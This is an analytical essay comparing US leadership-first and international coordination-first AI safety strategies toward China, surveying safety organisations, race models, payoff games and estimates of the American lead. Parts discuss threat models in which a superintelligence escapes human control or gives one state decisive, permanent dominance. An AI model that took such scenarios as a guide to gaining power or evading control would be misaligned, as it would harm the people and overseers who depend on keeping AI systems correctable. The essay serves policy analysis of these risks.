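# US leadership in AI or international coordination: which serves AI safety, and how safety groups that disagree can keep working together

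## The two strategies and who supports them

People who work on AI policy because they fear a catastrophe from advanced AI disagree about what the United States should do about China. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), and the American companies have so far been ahead. Supporters of the leadership-first strategy think the US and its allies should stay ahead of China and use their lead to make AI safe. Supporters of the coordination-first strategy think states, above all the US and China, should agree to limit or slow dangerous AI development.

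In this debate, a lead is how far one country's or company's best AI is ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months. A race is a contest in which each side mainly aims to reach some level of AI before the other, so being cautious puts a side at a disadvantage. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, or access to them abroad. The US imposed sweeping controls on chip sales to China in October 2022, and people arguing about the two strategies often end up arguing about those controls.

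### The post that put the question

*Are you here to win or the win the race?* [sic], a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer using the name EffectiveAdvocate, describes what this disagreement does to trust. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and that supplied many of the people and much of the money for early AI safety work. The post was online by April 2026. It probably dates from before November 2025, because it uses the initials OP for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving that month, though some people keep using old names.

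EffectiveAdvocate sees two groups that want safe AI. One wants to regulate AI as it exists today and to watch AI companies more closely, because slower development would give researchers more time to solve technical problems and society more time to adapt. Its members are cautiously optimistic about international cooperation. The other group is increasingly set on winning, often against China. It thinks that the US is ahead, that keeping the lead will also leave more time for safety, and that American leadership is in any case preferable to Chinese leadership.

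EffectiveAdvocate then admits to having grown wary of the second group, out of concern that winning will overshadow safety. EffectiveAdvocate now tends to discount the group's views and wonders whether cooperating with it is wise. EffectiveAdvocate offers no remedy but hopes to find a way to prevent a rift before the policy stakes rise further. In such a rift, groups with a shared aim would stop sharing information, discount each other's evidence and work against each other's policies.

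The post offers little evidence about the second group. EffectiveAdvocate gives no case in which one of these organisations traded safety for position, and is tentative about which group each belongs to, placing the Future of Life Institute in the first ("I think") and Open Philanthropy and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy "possibly" in the second. The post does show that at least one person in the field already judges how far to believe a group by its strategy.

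In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, divided the AI safety community in a similar way. His Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", where superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This camp believes that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B opposes racing because it believes that nobody could control the result, or that the race would end in tyranny or extinction.

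The two divisions are similar but sort some people differently. If someone supports export controls to keep China behind but also thinks nobody should build superintelligence, EffectiveAdvocate would probably put them with the racers, and Tegmark would put them in Camp B. Camp A can also include an American company that is racing only other American companies. Tegmark is himself a party to the dispute, and few people in Camp A would say they want their "in-group" to get there first.

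### What deal, and when

Two camps are too few to cover the range of positions, so it is more useful to classify each group by what deal with China it would accept, and when. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects public statements by experts on where the technology is heading, and these quotations illustrate much of the range.

At one end, some people want states to agree now, by treaty, that nobody will build superintelligence, and to check one another's compliance. Others take a nearby position: they want the US and China to slow down together, with limits on what AI systems may do or how fast companies may develop them, but no general halt. The scientists from China and the West who met in Beijing in 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety took roughly this second position. They proposed red lines as a means of international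 coordination, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

Others want to lead now and negotiate later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed this in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. Once it is clear that the US will win decisively, he wrote, "that's when we offer a deal to China and other adversaries". The US would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept safety norms and a regime to prevent its spread. He wants the offer made then partly because a rival facing certain defeat might otherwise try to sabotage the Western effort. Amadori and colleagues point out that supporters of this plan aren't usually confident that the democracies will win. They see China as a serious contender and think the US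 has to try to stay ahead.

In the most extreme version, the leader never negotiates. This position depends on a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The argument is that once AI systems do most AI research, whoever reaches that point first will improve faster than anyone else, and the gap will keep widening. The leader would use its lead to build new weapons and defences, perhaps good enough to disable a nuclear deterrent. It could then stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and keep its position permanently.

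It is hard to find a safety-focused group (an organisation whose stated main purpose in AI policy is to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI) that argues for this. The nearest example is from outside the field, a November 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, though recommending such a programme does not amount to ruling out talks. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an essay attacking the report, fairly objects that the commission had no substantive proof that China was racing towards AGI, and that Chinese plans seemed to be about industrial growth and regulation. The essay compares the report to the Cold War "missile gap", a Soviet advantage that American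 politicians warned of but that did not exist.

The two ends of the range differ largely over whether anyone will be able to control superintelligence. What Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine" includes the assumption that whoever builds it will be able to. Believers in the "extinction doctrine", also their term, expect roughly the same pace of progress and equally powerful systems, but think nobody is on course to learn how to control such a system in time. If they are right, it matters very little who builds it first. People in the middle of the range tend to be unsure about control, and many experts hedge between the doctrines, which is one reason a group's position can be hard for outsiders to identify.

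### Where the organisations stand

The groups at the treaty end are the easiest to place because they campaign for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent about two decades on the technical problem of making AI safe, then concluded that the work would not be ready in time and turned to arguing for an international halt. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general systems. ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. Its head, Andrea Miotti, is one of the four people who wrote the paper on the three doctrines, so that taxonomy comes from one side of the argument,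 though the paper's quotations are genuine.

The Future of Life Institute has moved towards the coordination-first position. Its open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Tegmark's own view doesn't quite fit the coordination-first label. He has argued that the US and Chinese governments would each hold back out of self-interest, since neither gains by letting one of its companies build something that would disempower the government. A treaty is therefore less of a precondition in his view than in MIRI's or PauseAI's.

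Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example of a group that favors leading now and negotiating later, if its chief executive's essays represent its position. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI companies in the democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". A few months earlier he had described how democracies might turn superiority in AI into a lasting advantage, and called the hopeful version an "eternal 1991". Companies change their positions on this subject quickly, so anyone weighing a partnership with Anthropic should look at what it has published since then.

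The Center for AI Safety doesn't fit neatly on the range. In 2023 it organised the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which people from both camps signed. In 2025 its director, Dan Hendrycks, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and they want the US to compete hard while keeping the technology away from terrorists. The strategy involves neither a treaty nor a plan for dominance. An AI safety researcher who had been a supportive reader of the Center's newsletter had already objected to its coverage of China in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*.

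Research institutes are even harder to classify, because they publish under their researchers' names and mostly take no institutional position. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, produced some of the early case for chip export controls. Its researchers also spent years telling Washington that China's AI was less advanced than people there believed, a message unlikely to encourage a race. Saif Khan, then at CSET, supported both strategies before the Senate in 2021. He asked for controls so that democracies would lead in advanced chips, and also for the US to look for ways to collaborate with China and avoid a race to the bottom.

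Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, urged the House Budget Committee in 2020 to seek multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. He has run the RAND Corporation, a large national security research institute, since 2022. RAND's researchers write about what happens if one country gets an AI "wonder weapon" first and about the instability that pursuing one could cause. Matheny gave his testimony before he joined RAND, so it does not represent RAND's position on either subject.

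EffectiveAdvocate was least sure about the last two organisations, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Coefficient Giving. IAPS, a Washington think tank, does a good deal of work on chip smuggling and export control enforcement, and has also published on what American and Chinese experts could usefully discuss in unofficial talks. Coefficient Giving funds groups across much of the field and has no single institutional view. Its staff disagree, and some count the chip controls as real progress against the worst risks.

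This evidence doesn't show that they are racers. A person can support chip controls to keep America in front, or because they slow one of the two competitors without speeding up the other. Better knowledge of where the chips are would also help with verification, the methods by which one party to an agreement can check that another keeps it, which coordination-first groups need most. EffectiveAdvocate's guess about the Future of Life Institute holds up. The post gives no reason for its guesses about Coefficient Giving and IAPS, and an interest in chip controls would not be enough to confirm them.

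### The other people who bring up China

The argument that America must not fall behind China also comes from companies and investors whose stated purpose is not safety and who use it to oppose regulation. Some of the suspicion probably belongs with them. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide published by the American nonprofit Higher Ground Institute, helps readers distinguish them from safety groups. Its edition from just after the midterm elections of November 2026 sorts the people who shape AI politics in the US into six groups.

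The faction she calls the Tech Right believes AI will bring abundance, regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and a single federal law should override state laws. Its main political network, Leading the Future, gets its money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The AI Safety faction believes advanced AI could be catastrophic, the leading companies need binding rules now, and both parties have to take responsibility for the issue.

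By that description, a leadership-first group can belong to the safety faction if it wants the rules as well as the lead. Anthropic, for example, gave $40 million to the faction's main political network while its chief executive was on record as wanting to stay ahead of China. Leadership-first safety groups want the lead so that there is time to make AI safe, whereas the Tech Right treats China as a reason to do without the rules. When a group's position is unclear, its record on binding domestic rules is a better guide than what it says about China.

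The line between the two sides is not always clear. Anthropic sells AI and would profit from weaker Chinese competition, whatever the reasons for its position. OpenAI's president funds one side, and Gage lists a political committee that draws on OpenAI staff as an ally of the other.

Most of the wider politics of AI has little to do with China. The AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. MAGA Populists, on the right, share some of their hostility to the industry, and both groups oppose data centres, which lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. The AI Ethics faction has influence but spends nothing on elections, and the Pragmatists work on the text of bills. A safety group that wants to pass legislation will need support from some of these people. That makes it hard to justify refusing to work with half of its own faction over China,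 unless that half really is making things worse.

People in policy groups, foundations and government offices first have to judge whether pursuing a US lead in AI is making things worse. That depends on whether a lead can improve safety at all, how large it is, what its holders do with it, and how competition affects talks with China and rules at home. They then have to decide whether to work with groups on the other side, and on which projects, in a field where a few funders pay for much of the work. Finally, they have to choose arrangements that let people keep disagreeing about China without discounting everything else the other side says.

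## Testing the argument that a US lead makes AI safer

The leadership-first argument has at least seven premises, and someone can accept most of them and still reject the conclusion:

- Powerful AI is close enough that today's decisions will affect who builds it.
- Whoever gets it first, and can control it, gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- The world would be much better off if the US had that advantage than if China did.
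- China will race whatever the US does.
- Being ahead gives the US time it would not otherwise have.
- The US will use that time to make AI safe.
- A country that is clearly ahead can get a better agreement than one that is level with its rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains nearly all of these. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and he wanted the US far enough ahead to spend part of its lead on safety before setting terms for everyone else. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes a more diplomatic version, an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, scale up quickly and gain "robust military superiority". It would share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it, until even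 its adversaries were better off giving up the contest.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote both men on military superiority and grant the point. They assume that the first superintelligence will be decisive and that governments know it, then argue that a race under those assumptions would be disastrous even for the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also grant most of the premises at first but question some of them later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, present the argument to scholars of international relations. The two later papers share two authors and draw on the first, so the three are not independent assessments.

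Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country racing to AGI as one that both avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its competitors. Katzke and Futerman explicitly separate a race to superintelligence from a policy of keeping a general technological advantage over China. A group that supports export controls and also wants binding safety rules in the US isn't racing in either sense, so some of the criticism below doesn't apply to it.

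### How decisive first place would be

The two camps disagree least about timing. People who want a treaty want it soon because they, like those who want a US lead, think powerful AI is near. Neither a race nor a treaty would be urgent if powerful AI were fifty years away. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many people now expect this within a decade.

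The claim that being first is decisive is much weaker. Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for it. The jump in military capability must be very fast, because other states could keep pace with a gradual one or interfere before it is complete. The new systems must also defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities has not been dominated. Rendall and colleagues mention the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

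Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country may need to be far ahead in AI to dominate its rivals. If AI capability were divided into numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing seem to imagine instead that at some level a system can dominate everyone below it, including a rival one level behind. Staying far ahead is difficult because rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers or steal the model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to reach the second or third of five levels of security, where only the fifth would stop a determined state.

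The usual answer is that even a short lead would become decisive, because it would widen by itself once AI systems did most AI research (an "intelligence explosion"). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this is also when people would be most likely to lose control of the systems, and that a country that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. Their reply is convincing if one already thinks control is hard, but someone who expects control to go well can still reasonably believe that a short lead would become decisive. This premise therefore depends on the same disagreement about control that divides the camps.

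*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of a race what they would do if the US reached AGI a year or two before China, since standing by while China caught up would waste the victory. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that countries rarely gain lasting power by having a technology first. Nuclear weapons are an exception, but even then America's enemies soon had their own. Supporters therefore need to say whether the US would use its lead to stop other programmes by force or to negotiate. Aschenbrenner, for one, said he wanted to negotiate.

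Katzke and Futerman think the window might never open, because the more decisive the prize, the more reason a rival has to attack first. They list three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might believe they could win. The first contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes. Secrecy looks impossible for a project that needs so many chips and so much power. The third means a close race, which the leadership-first strategy is supposed to avoid. So a comfortable lead that everyone believes will be decisive invites sabotage or a limited strike on data centres.

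This argument probably overstates the danger of a deliberate attack. Rendall and colleagues, who share its general conclusion, doubt that either government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like ordinary computing work. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. The risk would rise if one side could see that the other's systems were improving themselves, or if AI made an existing dispute worse. This could happen over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

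### Whether it matters which country wins

The best case for preferring an American victory starts from the risk that AI could make repression permanent. Repressive governments have so far depended on soldiers, police and officials who might one day refuse orders, and a government with obedient AI systems could do without them. China's rulers censor the press, face no election that could remove them and have detained Uyghurs on a vast scale. The American government has many faults, but voters can remove it, courts can overrule it and journalists can expose it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a moral version of this view, in which liberal democracies seem much less likely to abuse a decisive advantage, and might leave other countries alone or help them become freer.

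Critics of this argument don't have to claim that the Chinese government is as good as the American one, because the winner's values won't matter if the winner can't control the AI it has built. Max Tegmark, replying to Amodei, called the entente a delusion and the contest a "suicide race".

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if control succeeds, we should compare the two governments as they would be after one of them had such a system, when American checks on power might not work. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat any domestic opposition, and a race would give a few people control of it, quickly and in secret. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue against Aschenbrenner that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. There is also some doubt about how bad a Chinese victory would be, since most people in China live ordinary lives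 and China has not recently tried to conquer distant countries, although nobody can be sure how it would behave without rivals.

It is reasonable to prefer the US after hearing all this, but how much risk that preference justifies is a separate question. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers can help answer it. Suppose a future in which the US builds superintelligence and controls it is worth 1, and one in which humanity loses control is worth 0. Suppose also that if the US races, it has an 80% chance of being first, and that if it alone holds back, China will be first and have a 10% chance of losing control.

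If a controlled Chinese future is worth 0.5, racing is better as long as it keeps the chance of losing control below 50%. If a controlled Chinese future is worth 0.9, racing is better only if it keeps that chance below about 17%. So two people who agree on every technical fact can still disagree about racing if one thinks a Chinese victory would be terrible and the other thinks it would be somewhat worse than an American one.

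That calculation is also unfair to the coordination-first side, few of whom want the US to hold back alone. Suppose restraint has a 30% chance of producing an agreement. Under that agreement, the outcome would be as good as a controlled American one, and the risk of losing control would still be 10%. If the Chinese future is valued at 0.5, the risk at which racing stops being worthwhile falls from 50% to 35%. Someone who considers permanent totalitarianism worse than extinction would value the Chinese future below zero, and almost no level of risk would persuade them to let China lead. Seeking an agreement could still be better than racing, but only if the chance of getting one were high enough.

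### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", and the basic point is sound. A country twelve months ahead can stop for six months to work on safety and still be first, while a country one month ahead would lose its lead by doing the same. Anyone who thinks safety work takes time should agree that, other things equal, a longer lead makes it easier for the leader to do that work.

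But a country can use each month of its lead only once. Aschenbrenner wanted the lead both for extra safety work during an intelligence explosion and for bargaining with China. If a decisive advantage depends on how far ahead a country is, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect, then a country that pauses for six months to work on safety loses some of its bargaining power. Groups that put US leadership first seldom say how they would divide the lead between these purposes, and a funder could usefully ask them.

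How the country got the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume for simplicity that racing doubles the speed of development. Each generation of models is then the newest for half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it or use it for safety research. They therefore get less safety work done at every level of capability.

The best reply is that safety researchers need advanced models. Results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and stronger systems can do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher for this reason, and Google DeepMind also expected AI to help oversee AI. This is a good reason to want access to advanced systems, but it doesn't show that researchers should want AI to advance faster. It also doesn't address problems that aren't technical. Legislatures and diplomats won't work twice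 as fast because AI advances twice as fast, and people can still use an aligned system to start a war or support a dictator.

None of this counts against a lead gained by slowing China down. If export controls delay Chinese companies by six months and American companies keep their previous pace, American researchers lose nothing and have six more months to spare. Speeding up and holding a rival back affect safety work differently, though critics often treat them as parts of the same policy.

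A leading developer still has to stop if its next system would be unsafe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, borrowing from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, compare the most capable system a developer has built with the most capable system it could build safely. Safety research raises the second level, and testing shows how close the first is to passing it. Learning that the next system is unsafe is of little use if the developer cannot or will not stop. Much of current safety research consists of such testing, so its usefulness depends on developers' ability to stop, which competition weakens.

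Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current US government would use a lead in AI to improve safety. The Trump administration has announced a policy of "global AI dominance" and, in their judgement, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They object to this administration more than to the strategy, but the lead would belong to whichever administration is in office when it matters. Companies might use a lead differently, but we can only tell whether they do from their record.

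### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams that can get ahead by cutting corners on safety. It supports part of the case for a US lead and part of the case for international coordination.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum called the spread. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that this AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

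A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When one team succeeds, each loser gets 1 minus the enmity between teams. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level and one of them considers lowering it slightly. There is a gain and a cost:

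- The team becomes more likely to win, by the size of the cut divided by the spread. Each additional win is worth the safety level times the enmity, which is the difference between succeeding and watching a rival succeed.
- With equal teams, it would have won anyway in one race out of however many teams there are. In those races it has made a disaster more likely by the size of the cut.

Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost. Solving for safety gives:

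safety = spread ÷ (number of teams × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, a spread of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2. With two teams and half the enmity, safety rises to 1, meaning neither team skips any precautions. A wider spread also helps, because the most capable team then usually wins and taking more risk improves a team's chances very little.

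Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting a spread of 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
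| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger in every row of the table. A close race is dangerous when all capabilities are public because both leading teams know it is close. Even when capabilities are private, a weak team knows that it needs to take risks.

The last column matters most for the argument about leads. If everyone knows the capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity (again up to 1). To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by more than the lead. The leader can therefore raise its own safety to the highest level at which the second team is still unwilling to take that risk. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity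 raises it to 0.6.

In this model, a larger lead makes AI safer, and so does a less hostile relationship. A policy that increases both the lead and enmity could therefore raise or lower safety. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 but enmity grows from 0.5 to 0.8, safety falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. It is fair to apply this test to an export control or a speech about beating China, though nobody knows how to measure the lead or enmity in the real world.

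The leadership-first argument has another problem. The lead in the formula is the gap between the top two teams, whatever their nationality. If both are American companies, being far ahead of China won't make either more careful. A lead over China helps only if something restrains the American companies together, such as binding domestic rules or an agreement among them, so that their nearest unrestrained rival is Chinese.

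The model leaves out a lot. Teams choose once and can't negotiate, inspect one another or punish cheating. They can't steal a rival's model, bomb its data centres or share safety research. The only danger is an accident by the winner, which leaves out dictatorship and war, and every team dislikes every other team equally. Armstrong and colleagues mention possible refinements, including different levels of enmity between teams and uncertain information. They also warn that the secrecy their results seem to support could make it harder to build trust. This matters for any treaty, because inspectors would reveal some of the information that makes teams in the model more reckless.

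Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and a later one by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, to support the claim that racing means giving up some safety for speed. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't really support that claim, because they assumed that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit. If some safety work also makes systems more useful, and therefore more competitive, their model exaggerates the danger.

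### When each state fears the other will race

The claim that China will race whatever the US does fits the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with this game, which is how they think supporters of racing see the situation. If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if they had held back.

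But racing also risks catastrophe, even for a country that races alone. Suppose, for illustration, that this risk lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only for fear of being left behind. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

A state's best choice then depends on the probability, p, that it thinks the other will race. Racing gives an average payoff of 2.5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p, and holding back gives 3 × (1 − p), so racing is better only if p is above one third.

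| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | With the risk of catastrophe (illustrative) | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Racing is better if p is above | any value | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach their final numbers in three steps. First, they lower the payoff for both states racing, because of the risks. Second, they lower the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage is uncertain. Racing alone is then worth 3, the same as mutual restraint, so a state still never does worse by racing. Their argument therefore depends on the third step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. Someone who doubts those benefits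 could accept only the first two steps and still favour racing. It would be better to lower the payoff for racing alone to reflect the risk of catastrophe as well, as the illustrative numbers do.

They warn readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously. That is sensible, but the order alone doesn't determine what a government should do. In both the illustrative version of the game and their final one, mutual restraint is best and racing is a response to fear. But a government that sees a 50% chance of the other side racing should race in the first version and hold back in the second. If the situation is an assurance game, restraint could be stable, but whether a cautious government should risk it depends partly on the size of the payoffs.

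The threshold depends on two differences. The first is how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone, which depends largely on how hard superintelligence would be to control and whether building it first would be decisive. The second is how much a state gains by racing when its rival is already racing. That gain is large if a rival's victory would be a disaster and small if a two-sided race would probably kill everyone anyway. If the gain is zero or negative, holding back is right even when the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do when its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to race regardless of what the other state does.

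Their most important disagreement with the premise about China is that a state's own choices change p. If the US announces that it is racing for a decisive advantage, China has more reason to race, and the American belief that China would race comes true. In 2025 they doubted that an AGI race was under way, since governments had invested relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add that the US has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd for a country determined to win. If China isn't yet trying to reach superintelligence first, the US would be foolish to provoke it into trying.

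The choice is harder when the US and China are close. An essay in Lawfare argued that if the US has lost its lead and the two countries are level, they should race less. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives this some support, because in it two evenly matched rivals that know they are level take almost no precautions. A supporter of the leadership-first strategy can use the same formula to argue that the US should get ahead before the two are level. The dispute is then about whether the US could widen the gap without making China push harder. The formula doesn't cover this, because it treats the gap as fixed.

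Each side can do more than guess what the other will do. Suppose inspections give early warning of cheating, so that a state that held back alone can restart in time and gets 0.5 instead of 0. This raises the threshold in the illustrative game from one third to one half. Penalties for racing would also help by making it less attractive to the other side. The coordination-first argument is strong here because verification, if it works, can also provide many of the benefits people hope to get from racing, above all protection against a rival's surprise victory.

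A more difficult objection is that governments may rank the outcomes differently from their citizens. Ordinary Americans and Chinese would probably be better off under mutual restraint, but leaders who care about dominance might still prefer to race while the other side holds back. If either government has that preference, it faces a prisoner's dilemma even if its citizens don't, and reassurance won't be enough to stop it from racing. Katzke and Futerman avoid the problem by assuming that states mainly want to survive. Many states do, much of the time, but the language of dominance in American essays and policy gives Chinese officials reason to doubt that the US does.

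### Whether strength brings a better agreement

Leadership-first groups can reply that US readiness to race makes an agreement attractive to China. If China knew the US would hold back regardless, it could keep developing AI and give up nothing. A conditional policy, in which the US stops if China stops and continues if it doesn't, gives China a reason to sign. Many coordination-first supporters would accept that policy, since they want both countries to stop, not the US alone. The two sides disagree mainly over whether the US should first try to get much further ahead.

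Katzke and Futerman's argument about war is strongest at the moment Aschenbrenner chose for his offer, when China would have the least time left and the most to fear. Rendall and colleagues note that his plan requires China not to attack beforehand and the US then either to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or to disarm it without unacceptable harm. China would also find it hard to believe a US promise not to interfere in its affairs, because the US could soon break it safely. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits has the same weakness, although it would do more to win over countries that have no hope of leading in AI.

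The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the US, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. A large lead and a serious offer didn't produce an agreement, though one case can't settle what would happen with AI, where the lead might be larger and might keep growing.

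Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a possible third course, deterrence by sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but doubt it could last. Better algorithms and chips would gradually make large, visible data centres unnecessary, leaving fewer targets to threaten. If developers learned to defend against hacking, only missile strikes would remain, and a mistaken belief about what was inside a data centre could start a nuclear war. The threat also works only if every government already believes that its rival's project is intolerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't know whether deterrence or an open race would be more dangerous, and nobody else has shown which would be.

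Even without an agreement, a leader can help by giving away its safety research. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, because its own country would suffer too. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the US shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If American researchers learned how to keep powerful systems under control, China would have good reason to copy their methods. But some of this research may also make AI systems more capable, and a government worried about its lead will be reluctant to publish that part.

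## Checking how large the lead is and whether it is spent on safety

The leadership-first argument holds only if the lead is long enough to use for safety work and a developer is willing to use it that way. Outsiders can check both conditions only roughly. In late 2026, American companies were probably between four and twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic had by then chosen to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay is the best evidence so far that a company that wants the US to lead will slow down, but it is far shorter than the extra time Anthropic's chief executive says he wants.

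### How far ahead American companies are

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finding when an American model first scored as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 51 in June 2026 on an index that combines several difficult benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best American model by June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month gap doesn't measure how long Z.ai would need to gain the other nine points, which depends on how fast its models improve.

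Most published estimates of the lead compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the countries. The main estimates from 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress; the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a later estimate.

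| Estimate | Models behind | What the tests cover | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

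DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind on CAISI's tests and four to seven months behind on AISI's. The choice of tests can therefore change the estimated lead by one to four months, and four months is a lot when the whole lead may be only eight.

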